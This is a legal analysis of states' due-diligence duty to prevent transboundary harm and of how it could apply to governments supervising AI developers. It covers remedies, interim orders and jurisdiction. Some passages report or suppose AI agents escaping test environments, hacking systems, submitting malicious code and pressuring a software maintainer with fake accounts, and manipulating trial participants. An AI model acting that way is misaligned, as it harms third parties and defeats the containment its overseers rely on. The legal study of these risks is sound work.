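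In July 2026, Oyarzábal (2026) identified two other open questions in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation*. One is whether a state that is not directly injured can seek compensation on behalf of one that is. The other is whether compensation is still available if another state has already invoked the breach but asked only for it to stop. The November judgment does not directly resolve either question, because the Court ordered compensation for the Rohingya and not for Bangladesh. On 30 July 2026 the International Law Commission added the identification and legal consequences of obligations erga omnes to its programme, with Masahiko Asada as Special Rapporteur. That work may show how far the climate opinion's reasoning extends to other dangers.

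### What the plant's neighbour could obtain

The table lists the main remedies under the conduct reading. Under the split reading, the neighbour could obtain the remedies in the first two columns, but only for the failure to notify.

| | Year 2: the tank is cracked | Year 3: the firm replaces the tank | Year 3: the tank bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Warn the neighbour and deal with the crack | Supervise the new tank with due care | Limit the spill and supervise the plant properly |
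| Cessation | End the neglect | Only if the neglect continues | End any continuing neglect |
| Assurances and guarantees of non-repetition | If there is a risk of repetition | If there is a risk of repetition | If there is a risk of repetition |
| Declaration of breach | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compensation | No | No | For proven loss that the breach caused |

Performance and cessation overlap when the wrong is an omission, since officials can stop neglecting a tank only by dealing with it. But a state must perform its duty for as long as the duty binds it, even if it has never breached that duty, while the obligation to cease applies only during a continuing breach. In *Rainbow Warrior*, New Zealand asked the arbitrators to order France to send its two agents back to Hao. The arbitrators refused because the period the agents should have spent there had ended by then and France no longer had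 any obligation to keep them on the island.

The duty to supervise a plant has no end date, which helps the neighbour. Under the climate opinion, cessation may require a state to revoke wrongful laws or administrative measures. If the state of origin had formally exempted old tanks from inspection, a court could require it to withdraw the exemption. A court would probably not prescribe a particular repair, since the state may choose among reasonable safeguards. It could more easily order the state to deal with the danger by a certain date and let it decide how.

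Assurances are promises not to repeat the breach, while guarantees are practical steps such as a new inspection law. Both are suited to a case where the firm replaces the tank but the inspectors remain inactive. They have been hard to obtain because the Court normally presumes that a state will not repeat conduct the Court has declared wrongful, as it did in the case about Uruguay's pulp mills. According to EJIL: Talk!, this presumption played no part in the Court's reasoning about Myanmar. The Court considered the nature of the obligation, the gravity of the wrong and the risk of repetition. It relied on the continuing exclusion of the Rohingya and Myanmar's persistent denial that any harm had occurred.

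A state neighbouring a badly supervised plant could use the same three factors. It would point to other cracked tanks that inspectors had ignored, or to a ministry that still insisted nothing had been wrong. But neglecting a chemical tank is far less grave than genocide, and even in the genocide case the Court refused The Gambia's request to order Myanmar to grant citizenship to all Rohingya, which it thought went too far in the circumstances.

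A declaration is the easiest remedy to justify when there has been no loss, and the Court gave one in *Corfu Channel* for the British minesweeping. A declaration would bind the state of origin in its dispute with the neighbour, so if the tank burst a year later, the government could not argue that it had known nothing of the danger or that its supervision had been adequate when the court ruled.

Compensation requires financially assessable damage and a causal link to the breach. As Oyarzábal notes, an affront to a state's rights calls for satisfaction instead, such as an apology. The case is harder if the neighbour spends money in year 2 on an emergency barrier at its waterworks, which it might call a loss caused by the neglect. The climate opinion allows compensation for expenses that result from environmental damage, but it does not address money spent before any damage occurs. The *Trail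 Smelter* arbitrators refused to reimburse the United States for its investigations. The neighbour therefore cannot count on recovering the cost.

### Interim orders

A final judgment may come too late. The Gambia waited seven years for one, but it got an order for provisional measures in about ten weeks. These measures protect the rights in dispute until the final decision, and the International Court of Justice has held since 2001 that its orders for them are binding.

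The judges can order interim measures without finding that the respondent has breached anything. They ask whether they appear to have jurisdiction, whether the rights claimed are at least plausible, and whether the measures requested would protect those rights. There must also be a real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice to the rights before the case ends. The judges do not have to choose between the conduct reading and the event reading first, because even a duty that is breached only by harm gives the neighbour a right that the court can protect in the meantime.

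In July 2006 the International Court of Justice refused, by fourteen votes to one, to stop Uruguay from building the pulp mills. Argentina had not shown that construction threatened irreparable damage to the river, or that pollution from the finished mills would cause such damage, and neither mill was due to open before August 2007 anyway. The Court was also not convinced that its final judgment would be too late to remedy any failure to consult. It warned Uruguay that it was building at its own risk, but in 2010 it let the finished mill stand.

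Uruguay's own request also failed. It asked the Court to order Argentina to clear the roads and bridges between the two countries that Argentine protesters were blocking. In January 2007 the Court again refused by fourteen votes to one, because the blockades had not stopped construction of the Botnia mill and posed no imminent risk to Uruguay's rights under the river treaty. Economic losses from the blockades were not enough to justify an order.

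The *MOX Plant* order of 3 December 2001 shows what a claimant may obtain even if it cannot prove urgency. Britain was about to start up a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, to make nuclear fuel from plutonium and uranium. Ireland feared radioactive pollution and asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to suspend the plant until an arbitral tribunal could take over the case. The law of the sea treaty allows interim orders to protect the parties' rights and to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. But the judges considered only the short period before the arbitrators could begin work, and Britain had assured them that the plant would cause no extra shipments of radioactive material by sea before the summer of 2002. The judges found no urgent need to suspend it.

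The judges nevertheless unanimously ordered the two governments to exchange information about the plant's possible effects on the Irish Sea, monitor the risks and work out measures to prevent pollution. They based this on the duty to cooperate and on "prudence and caution". A similar order would help the neighbour of the chemical plant a great deal, because in year 2 it mainly lacks the inspection report.

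The Court was more willing to act in January 2020, when it unanimously ordered Myanmar to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts. According to Global Issues' *Top UN Court Orders Myanmar to Protect Rohingya from Genocide* (2020), about 600,000 Rohingya were still in the country, and the Court considered them extremely vulnerable. The harm they faced, the destruction of a people, was plainly irreparable, and the Court noted that Myanmar had not presented concrete measures to protect their right to exist as a group. The absence of safeguards thus helped to show that the danger was real. The Court also ordered Myanmar to preserve evidence and to report regularly on its compliance. IIMM reports that in 2026 the Court found that Myanmar had violated the part of the order about evidence.

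This order did not rest entirely on risk, because soldiers had already killed thousands of Rohingya in 2017. The judges could infer future danger from past violence, whereas Argentina had only forecasts about mills that did not yet exist. The cracked tank falls between the two cases because it exists and is defective but has not leaked. The neighbour could rely on the Court's statement in 2020 that a case is urgent if the harmful acts can "occur at any moment" before the final decision. The neighbour would still have to show that a spill would do irreparable damage, for example by poisoning people or destroying a fishery, rather than just cause costs that the state of origin could repay.

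An interim order would be harder to obtain against the high-stakes plant, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $100 billion accident. Over a seven-year case, the chance of an accident is about 0.7 per cent. The damage would be irreparable in any ordinary sense, but a court that requires an "imminent" risk may consider a chance below one in a hundred too low. The Court has never set a numerical threshold or said whether a lower probability is enough when the possible disaster is larger. Due diligence depends on both probability and severity, so a state may owe its neighbour extensive precautions against a danger too improbable to justify an interim order.

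### No court without consent

All these remedies require a court that can hear the case. A state can accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in advance through a general declaration, which covers disputes with other states that have made one. Fewer than half of the UN's members have such a declaration in force. A state can also consent through a clause in a treaty, as Uruguay did in the 1975 river treaty and Myanmar did in the Genocide Convention, or by agreeing to a particular case. A treaty clause covers only disputes about that treaty, and no general treaty gives the Court jurisdiction over the customary duty to prevent harm.

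A court needs a state's consent to hear a claim against it, even when the state owes the duty in question to the whole world (an obligation erga omnes). In 1995, the Court ruled on Portugal's claim against Australia over a treaty with Indonesia about the seabed off East Timor. It agreed that self-determination is an obligation erga omnes, but held that this was separate from jurisdiction. It could not judge Australia's conduct without first judging Indonesia's, and Indonesia had not consented. The climate opinion therefore widens the group of states that may complain, but does not give any court jurisdiction to hear their claims.

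The United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are based, do not accept the Court's general jurisdiction. The United States ended its acceptance in 1986, during a case that Nicaragua had brought over American support for armed rebels. The case continued because a state cannot withdraw from one already under way, and the Court ruled against the United States, which then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. In 1972 the People's Republic of China refused to recognise the previous government's 1946 acceptance, and it has not made one of its own. Both countries have reservations to the Genocide Convention clause that The Gambia used, so no state could sue either of them under that clause without that country's consent.

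China is somewhat more exposed to a claim under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which provides for compulsory arbitration. In 2006 it opted out of arbitration for disputes over maritime boundaries, military activities and some other subjects, but not over marine pollution in general. A claimant would have to show a danger to the sea. In a case the Philippines brought, arbitrators found in 2016 that China had failed to prevent Chinese fishermen from damaging reefs in the South China Sea, and had not properly assessed the effects of building artificial islands. China took no part in the case and rejects the award. The United States has never joined the Convention.

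Even without a court, a state can send a claim under Article 43 and offer to negotiate or arbitrate. A formal complaint about poor supervision, sent in year 2 and stated in legal terms, would be the kind of practice that Ago could not find, even if the state of origin rejected it. Other governments' reactions would also matter. What further pressure a claimant may apply, including countermeasures, is a separate question.

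### What the General Assembly could ask

Article 96 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly ask the Court for an advisory opinion on any legal question. No state can veto the request, and the Court does not need the consent of the states whose conduct is at issue. Its predecessor refused in 1923 to give an opinion on a dispute between Finland and Soviet Russia, partly because Russia had not consented. The present Court has not refused a General Assembly request on that ground. It answered questions about Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory in 2004 and about Britain's control of the Chagos Islands in 2019, although both states objected.

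An advisory opinion would be better suited to clarifying when a breach occurs than to resolving the case of the cracked tank. In advisory proceedings, the Court is poorly placed to establish what an inspectorate knew about a particular plant, and it could not order repairs or compensation. But it could say whether a state that fails to exercise due diligence breaches the duty to prevent harm even if no harm follows, and how Article 14(3) applies to that duty.

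The Court left the timing of breaches open in 2025 because it depended on the facts of each case. A new request could avoid that difficulty by asking, in the abstract, whether a state breaches its duty of due diligence if it knows of a serious danger, has the means to reduce it and does nothing, but no damage occurs. It could also ask whether the answer is the same for dangers outside environmental law. The climate opinion came 28 months after the request, so governments would need to ask well before they expected to rely on the answer.

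## Does the duty apply to states that supervise AI developers?

The cases on a state's duty to supervise concern mills, roads, seabed mining and emissions, and no international court has applied them to AI developers. A government that supervises an AI developer badly can be in breach only if it owes other states a duty to take care in that supervision. Governments have disagreed since 2015 about the related question of whether a state must stop hackers from using its territory. That debate gives a claimant some help with AI, but training a large AI model is more like running a chemical plant than like hacking.

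### Beyond the environment

Lawyers can extend an old rule to a new technology in two ways. The first is to show that the rule is general and that nothing exempts the new activity. The International Court of Justice did this in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, when it applied the laws of war to weapons of the future as well as the past. ELAC (2022), an Oxford institute that studies ethics, law and armed conflict, likewise treats international law as technology-neutral, and discusses a duty to prevent significant transboundary cyber harm. The second is to find states that have followed the rule in the new field because they thought the law required it. Few states have done so for AI, so this method favours the state of origin, while the first favours the claimant.

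*Corfu Channel* supports the first method, because the Court derived Albania's duty from general principles and the danger, a minefield, was not environmental. But the more detailed duty of supervision, with its permits, inspections and assessments, comes largely from environmental cases, and the Court's 2025 climate opinion stated the duty only for the environment. An environmental duty would be enough for some AI accidents. If an AI system running a chemical plant released chemicals into a border river, the downstream state could rely on the existing cases without any argument about AI.

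The International Law Commission's Prevention Articles also protect people and property, but only from an activity's physical consequences. They cover the danger that stored weapons might explode, but not that somebody might fire them. By analogy, the Articles would probably not cover the risk that terrorists use an AI model to design a pathogen. A model that escapes its developer's control and shuts down foreign hospitals is a harder case. The danger comes from the activity itself, as with the explosion, but it reaches the victims through computer networks rather than fire or pollution.

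### Hackers and the states that host them

In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used" for internationally wrongful acts involving information and communications technology. A later group explained in a report published in 2021 that if a state is aware of such an act, or another state notifies it in good faith, it should take reasonable and feasible steps to detect, investigate and address the problem. States need not monitor all activity on their networks, and a state that lacks the capacity to respond may ask other states or private firms for help. An incident that comes from a state's territory does not by itself make that state responsible.

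The experts wrote "should" and treated the norm as voluntary. Governments disagree about whether a binding duty exists alongside it. *Due diligence*, a page by CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, collects their statements. France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Switzerland are among the states that consider due diligence binding online, and the African Union took the same view in January 2024. Britain argued in 2021 that states had called the norm non-binding, so there was not yet enough state practice for a customary rule. Israel did not think a binding rule existed, and New Zealand was not yet convinced of one. The United States had found no state practice or legal belief to support a general obligation of due diligence, although it thought that a state must take reasonable steps once it is notified of harmful activity.

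Britain's inference is questionable because states can agree on a voluntary norm without denying that the law already requires something similar. Canada made this point in 2022, while it was still studying whether a binding rule existed.

Most governments that accept the duty apply it to what a state should have known as well as what it knew. Norway thinks a state is more likely to be at fault for missing well-known malware than for missing a sophisticated new kind. New Zealand would require actual knowledge, if there is a duty at all. Japan presumes that a state must use its influence to prevent a serious cyber operation if it receives credible notice that people it supports may be planning one.

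The best-known expert study is the second *Tallinn Manual* of 2017. According to CCDCOE, its experts agreed unanimously that states have a due diligence obligation online, but the obligation does not include a duty of prevention. The host state must take feasible measures to end operations that affect another state's rights and have serious adverse consequences for it. This rule would usually not cover a hacker who is still writing the software.

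Some governments have gone further and made harm a condition. Costa Rica took the event reading of the *Corfu Channel* duty in 2023, when it said that a state may breach the duty if it knows or should know of the act, fails to take reasonable action, "and the harm materializes". But Costa Rica also recognised a separate duty to prevent significant transboundary harm, without attaching that condition, and extended this duty beyond the environment and to non-physical harm. The Netherlands and the Czech Republic also think that due diligence applies only if the victim state suffers serious adverse consequences.

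Ireland and Austria are closer to the conduct reading. Ireland holds that a state must take reasonable measures once it is aware of an identifiable risk that people within its jurisdiction intend to carry out harmful operations. Austria thinks a government must build the minimum capacity it needs to exercise diligence, and gives the example of a state that refuses to investigate a known group of hackers. Norway's position has elements of both readings. It applies due diligence to any hazardous activity that creates a risk of transboundary harm and treats the failure to take diligent steps as the breach, but it sees no legal basis for a general obligation to prevent cyber operations.

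The positions have moved little since then. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) records a July 2025 meeting, one of the last in five years of UN talks on cybersecurity. The European Union regretted that the draft report did not reflect states' discussions of due diligence. The United States refused to accept a dedicated group on international law because it feared that certain states would use it to promote new binding obligations. In June 2026 UNIDIR still listed as open questions the legal status of due diligence, the conduct it requires, the necessary knowledge and the threshold of harm.

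### Why a data centre is easier to supervise

Israel's 2020 argument against extending environmental rules to cyberspace is much weaker when applied to advanced AI. Israel argued that a state usually controls or oversees the activity that causes pollution, such as when it regulates a power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. This is a reasonable point about hackers, who can work from a rented room, but a small number of known companies train the most capable AI models in large data centres.

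Governments can also choose which training runs to examine. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reports that South Korea and China both use a reference point of roughly 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to help identify the most advanced systems. A state with such a threshold could monitor only a handful of companies, so the objection that nobody can monitor a whole network is weak here.

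Another reason the UN norm fits AI developers badly is that it concerns wrongful acts, usually ones already under way, while training a model is normally lawful. The harm prevention duty has always covered dangerous but lawful activities. A claimant should therefore start with the examples of the mills and the chemical plant, and use the cyber debate mainly to show that many governments do not limit due diligence to the environment.

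That argument is good against a state such as Norway, which has accepted that the nature of the activity does not matter. It is weaker against the United States and China, which host most of the leading developers. The United States has denied that due diligence is a general obligation, and a state that objects persistently while a customary rule is forming may not be bound by it. China told the UN in 2021 that no state shall knowingly allow its territory to be used for digital activities that undermine "national security or interests". That wording is broad, but China did not explain how much care it requires or whether it covers accidents.

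### An obligation to guard against extinction

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states must already act to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. Their argument has four steps and does not rely on the duty between neighbours.

They accept that scientists disagree about the probability of extinction from AI, but they think it is above zero. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They add that humanity may get only one chance to avoid the danger, because it might never regain control of a system more intelligent than humans.

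Next, they argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law that applies beyond environmental law, citing treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, world trade rules on food safety, and European Union judgments on public health. They also argue that the principle obliges states to act, rather than only permitting them to. Their main authority is the Seabed Disputes Chamber's 2011 opinion, which made precaution part of a sponsoring state's due diligence.

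Druzin and colleagues end their argument with the right to life, which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and several regional treaties protect. These treaties bind states, not companies, but a state must protect people against private threats and against threats that no human directs. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to natural disasters. For dangerous activities, it expects rules on licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision. Druzin and colleagues propose that states make such rules for AI, but they leave the details to later work.

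The last step also affects the date of a breach. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, wrote in General Comment 36 that states may violate the right to life through threats "even if such threats and situations do not result in loss of life". This applies the conduct reading to a treaty duty. The Committee's comments do not bind states, but the International Court of Justice has given great weight to its interpretation of the Covenant.

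*Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) is weaker support than it appears for Druzin and colleagues' claim that a threat need not be imminent. The Committee considered the danger that rising seas would pose to Torres Strait islanders over the following 10 to 15 years. It found that Australia had violated some of the islanders' rights, but not their right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islands. A government that hosts an AI developer could make the same defence as long as the worst outcome seemed years away.

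The law professor John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, objects to the policy behind the argument, saying that regulation would sacrifice substantial and certain benefits to avoid a danger that experts dispute. Druzin and colleagues reply that the 1992 Rio Declaration calls for cost-effective measures, which is a different standard from weighing all costs against all benefits. They also note that Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, supports an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for disasters whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a fair answer to McGinnis about what governments ought to do, but it does not show that states have accepted a legal duty to do it.

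### The case against the United States

Advocates of AI regulation have made a narrower case against the United States under the same Covenant, which the country ratified in 1992. They start from the Human Rights Committee's view that a state must take adequate measures against reasonably foreseeable threats to life. According to the Committee, this duty covers the activities of companies based in the state, including their direct and foreseeable effects on people abroad.

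The advocates cite the White House's 2023 update to its AI research strategy, which mentioned "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", to show that the harm was foreseeable. Artificial general intelligence means a system that can match people at intellectual work in general. They date the duty from the release of ChatGPT because, they say, it made the danger seem real to the public and officials. They argue that licensing and supervision are ordinary measures well within the government's power, so failing to adopt them violates the right to life.

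The United States has told the Committee that it does not accept two of these premises, namely that the duty protects people outside its territory and that it covers the acts of private companies. Without them, the case would cover neither foreign victims nor AI developers. The evidence of knowledge is also weak, because a sentence in a research strategy shows only that officials had heard of the risk, not that they thought it likely enough to require a law.

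The case has one practical advantage, which is that the United States has agreed to let other states that have made the same declaration bring complaints against it to the Committee. However, the procedure cannot end in a binding decision.

### Precaution, science and consent

Both arguments require an existing duty to which precaution can apply. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge the authorities against them. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle or a customary rule. Some scholars confine it to the environment, and James Crawford thought it could be read as justifying regulation rather than requiring it. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice accepted only that precaution may help to interpret a treaty. In the seabed and climate opinions, precaution raised the level of care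 under duties that states already had. If the right to life or the harm prevention duty covers AI, a state must not wait for scientific certainty before acting, but if neither does, precaution probably cannot create a duty on its own.

The science on AI risk is also less settled than it was on climate change. Druzin and colleagues themselves place AI extinction among the threats whose existence scientists dispute. Opinio Juris' *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan and the Need for Governance* (2025) argues that even a low probability makes the risk significant, because the harm would be enormous. The Commission's definition similarly includes a low probability of disastrous harm. But a claimant would still have to show that the probability is more than speculation, and a court might find experts of equal standing on both sides.

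A claimant could avoid much of this difficulty by alleging a smaller danger. GCSP lists four catastrophic risks on which governments are beginning to agree, and loss of control over an autonomous system is the most debated of them. Hardly any government disputes that a capable model could help a terrorist make a pathogen. Hostile states have already used advanced models to automate cyberattacks. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) similarly distinguishes catastrophic AI harm, whose likelihood and causes remain contested, from smaller injuries across borders that have already occurred, such as an American chatbot's false statements about an Australian mayor.

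Many of the measures that would reduce the risk of extinction from AI would also reduce smaller dangers, such as testing before release, better security and prompt reporting of incidents. A state that ignored warnings about intrusions into foreign computers could therefore breach its duty of due diligence without any court having to decide whether AI might cause extinction.

The remaining problem is whether states have consented to such a duty. The Council of Europe adopted the first binding treaty on AI in 2024, but the treaty does not specifically address the risk of extinction. Governments have passed many other rules on AI, but usually without suggesting that international law required them to, and state practice does not create customary law without that belief. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews a growing number of proposals for new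 agreements. Some of these might only make an existing duty more precise, but the proposals would probably start from a duty to prevent AI catastrophes if states had clearly accepted one.

The evidence gives some support to a general duty of care over AI development that poses a plausible risk of significant harm abroad, although the United States could contest that duty. The evidence does not support a specific rule that states must reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

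### What governments knew by December 2026

If the duty applies, governments can hardly claim they were unaware of the danger. In November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, recognised in the Bletchley Declaration that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio and other experts prepared for governments, warned in 2025 of a possible "marginalisation or extinction of humanity", in the passage that Scholefield and colleagues quote.

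Those warnings are general, like knowing that chemical tanks sometimes crack. The companies' own disclosures are closer to a report about a particular tank. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed by December 2026 that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Even if these intrusions caused no significant harm, a regulator that has read about them knows that the companies' containment has failed and should ask what a more capable agent might do.

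Bloomberg also reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. According to The Next Web, the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts the companies' tests, during which the agents escaped, outside the regulation.

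The European Union is mainly a market for American developers and a potential victim of any harm they cause. Its member states do not control the data centres where most of the training happens. But EU rules are evidence of what a government with substantial means can do, which helps a court decide what care is reasonable elsewhere.

President Trump chose a lighter approach in June 2026. GCSP describes his executive order as setting up a voluntary framework in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release. The order rejects mandatory licensing. California and New York have gone further in some respects by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents, in New York's case within about 72 hours. These laws count in the United States' favour because international law treats the acts of its constituent states as acts of the United States.

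On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare called the outcome a licensing system in practice. The episode matters to a due diligence claim because the standard depends on a state's means, and a government that has made a company withdraw its best models can't easily argue that it has no means of influencing AI developers.

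The episode doesn't prove that American supervision is adequate. Access shortly before release may come too late if the danger arises while a company is training or testing a model. Other governments also can't easily check what happens in practice. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. On the conduct reading, a claimant would have to show that a reasonable government would have done more. A court that defers to regulators might accept a mix of voluntary testing, state laws and occasional intervention. The claim would be stronger if officials had received a specific warning about one developer and ignored it.

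### The British test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a British government department, so its conduct counts as Britain's own, without any need to show that Britain failed to supervise a company. In July 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with the model's cyber safeguards turned off. The institute reported in October that the model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, but that no harm resulted.

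Britain probably could not defend itself by arguing that no official told the model to attack the project. The institute was running the model as a tool, much as a government laboratory might run an experiment with a virus. If the virus escaped, the government could not treat the escape as a third party's act. The Articles on State Responsibility also contain no general requirement of intent.

It is harder to say which obligation Britain might have breached. If the project and its maintainer were in Britain, the test may not have affected another state's rights. If they were in another state, that state could allege a violation of its sovereignty. This claim would not depend on damage, as the British minesweeping in *Corfu Channel* shows. But Britain does not accept that a separate rule on sovereignty applies to cyber operations.

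The other state could also rely on the harm prevention duty, which covers a government's own projects, such as the road Costa Rica built. On the event reading, the claim would fail because the test did no harm. On the conduct reading, a court would ask what the institute knew about the model beforehand, how much damage the malicious code could have done, and whether the institute could have used a copy of the project on a closed network. On the split reading, the court would ask only whether the institute had assessed the danger to other countries and, if that assessment confirmed a risk of significant harm, whether it had notified them.

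The institute later replayed the scenario and found that telling the model the target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. If the institute ran a similar test with the same model and an open connection, Britain could not claim that the result was unforeseeable.

### A training run that officials may not inspect

Suppose an AI developer's agent has broken out of a test environment and entered the computers of several foreign firms. The company is about to train a much more capable successor. In January its engineers warn the technology ministry that the new model could do the same to hospitals and power grids, and that the company has no reliable way to contain it. No law lets officials enter the data centre, read the test results or stop the training. The ministry asks for the results, but the company refuses and officials do nothing more.

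After training ends in September, either the model gets out of the company's control and disables hospitals in another country, or the company discovers the problem in time and deletes the model. As with the chemical plant, the officials behave the same way in both cases.

The state of origin cannot excuse a failure to inspect by pointing out that its domestic law gave officials no power to do so. The tribunal in the *Alabama* arbitration rejected the same kind of excuse. The legislature is part of the state, and it could have given officials that power.

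The lack of a power to inspect may still affect when the breach began. Due diligence requires a state to do what a reasonable government could do in the time available, and few parliaments could pass a good inspection law in a week. If the first warning of any kind came in January, the state might need some months to legislate. In the meantime it could use its existing powers, such as emergency legislation, export controls or the conditions in government contracts. If experts had been warning about such models for years, the law should already have existed, and the breach began before the engineers wrote to the ministry. A poor state without specialists would have a better defence, though it would still be expected to ask for help.

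The table shows the result under each reading, assuming that the harm prevention duty covers AI and that the state had time to act before September.

| | January to September: officials know of the danger and do nothing | The model disables foreign hospitals | The company deletes the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event reading | No breach | Breach, dating from the harm | No breach at any time |
| Conduct reading | Breach, once a reasonable government would have obtained or used the power to intervene | The earlier breach has now caused damage | The earlier breach still happened |
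| Split reading | Breach only if the state had to assess the risk or notify other states | Breach of the substantive obligation as well | Only a procedural failure could have been a breach |

The answer is least certain under the split reading. In *Pulp Mills* a government had authorised the factories, and in the 2015 case a government had built the road, so each state had an obvious point at which to require an assessment. Here the state of origin has authorised nothing, because it has no licensing system. It might therefore argue that it never had to assess the training run and that, without an assessment, it had no duty to notify, which would allow a state to avoid a procedural breach by regulating less.

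The Prevention Articles would close this gap, because they require prior authorisation for any activity within their scope. But a duty to set up a licensing system is substantive, and on the split reading a state does not breach a substantive obligation until harm occurs. To close the gap, a court that kept to the split reading would have to find that the duty to assess applies to known private projects even where no permit is needed. The Court's 2015 wording, which referred to a state planning an activity, does not clearly extend the duty to such projects.

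Notification is also difficult. A map shows who lives downstream of a chemical plant, but a model that spreads through computer networks could harm people in any country, so the state of origin would not know which governments to warn. That uncertainty is no reason to warn nobody. The state could warn every government, or begin with those whose companies the earlier agent had entered.

If the harm prevention duty does not cover AI, the state of origin has not breached it on any reading, even if the hospitals lose power. The victims' state would then have to rely on another obligation, such as the right to life under the Covenant. On the Human Rights Committee's interpretation, the state of origin could have violated that right before September, whether or not the company deleted the model.

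## What pressure may states apply before a catastrophe that would leave no claimant?

If an escaped AI model disables hospitals abroad, the victims' government can still demand reparation from the state that failed to supervise the developer. If a model caused human extinction, no government would be left to claim, and none to pay. That possibility is the basis of an argument against the event reading:

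1. On the event reading, a state breaches the harm prevention duty only when harm occurs.
2. Before the harm, no other state can bring a claim for breach of that duty.
3. After an extinction-level event, nobody could bring a claim, hear it or pay reparation.
4. Where the danger is human extinction, therefore, nobody could ever enforce the duty by claiming for its breach.

The proposed conclusion is that a state must be able to breach the duty before damage occurs, because governments cannot have meant the duty to be unenforceable in the case of the worst disasters.

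### The law as it is and as it should be

The four steps are sound for a sudden disaster but weaker for one that comes in stages. If a model first shut down a few hospitals, the victims' state would have a claim on any reading of the law, perhaps in time to prevent something worse.

But the conclusion does not follow from these premises. Customary law depends on what states do and believe they must do, and states can accept a badly designed rule. Many international duties bind states over which no court has jurisdiction. Even on the event reading, the duty has some effect before harm occurs, since a court with jurisdiction could order interim measures.

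The International Court of Justice used similar reasoning in *Bosnian Genocide*, but only to decide when the duty to act begins. It still held that a state does not breach that duty unless genocide occurs. Genocide can destroy the people it wrongs, but other states survive to bring the claim, so the Court had no reason to consider a harm that leaves no claimant.

The argument is more useful where the authorities conflict, as the 2007 judgment and the 2025 climate opinion arguably do. A court choosing between two defensible interpretations may prefer the one that lets the rule serve its purpose. But the argument supports finding a breach before damage occurs only when the catastrophe would leave no claimant, which is not true of an accident like a burst chemical tank.

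Even governments that fear extinction may need the threat of a lawsuit to act carefully. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivalry could push officials to accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be falling behind. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. If rivalry has this effect, states need a way to pressure one another early. That is a good reason to want a rule that due diligence can be breached before damage occurs, but it is not evidence that states have adopted one.

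### The same gap in domestic law

American liability law has a similar gap. As the law professor Gabriel Weil observes in *Your AI Breaks It?*, nobody could sue over human extinction. And if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt the company that built it, so the company would have no financial reason to prevent even greater harm.

Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer severe side effects. The company would pay for their injuries and for the uninsurable risk that the system's behaviour revealed.

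Punitive damages for near misses work only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil estimates that if there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If insurers would cover at most $10 billion, the limit is $10 trillion. With only ten near misses for each catastrophe, it falls to $100 billion.

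Weil's remedy still applies only after somebody is hurt, so when there is no warning it has the same weakness as the event reading. It would also be hard to adopt in international law, because reparation between states repairs a loss and does not punish. Weil also expects governments to respond less to liability than companies do. If near misses turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring official approval of AI systems, as for new medicines. A legislature can impose that requirement by statute. Between states, the nearest equivalents to a statute are a treaty and a binding Security Council resolution, which suggests that the no-claimant argument is mainly a case for reform.

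### What each kind of pressure requires

States can already put pressure on a careless government in several ways, and most of them do not depend on a breach.

| | Prior breach? | Injured state? | Actual damage? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | No | No | No | The other government may ignore it |
| Retorsion | No | No | No | The acting state must respect its own obligations |
| Countermeasures | Yes | Yes; the right of other states is unsettled | No, but the injury limits the response | No force or threat of force |
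| Necessity | No | No | No, but there must be a grave and imminent peril | The act must be the only way to avert the peril |
| Security Council measures | No | No | No, but the Council must find at least a threat to the peace | Any permanent member can veto them |

In the training-run example, engineers warn the technology ministry in January that a new model could attack hospitals and power grids, and the ministry does nothing effective before training ends in September. If the warning becomes public in February, other governments can protest at once and ask for the test results. They don't need to accuse the state of origin of breaking the law, although a protest that did so would be better evidence of how states understand the duty.

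### Lawful but unfriendly

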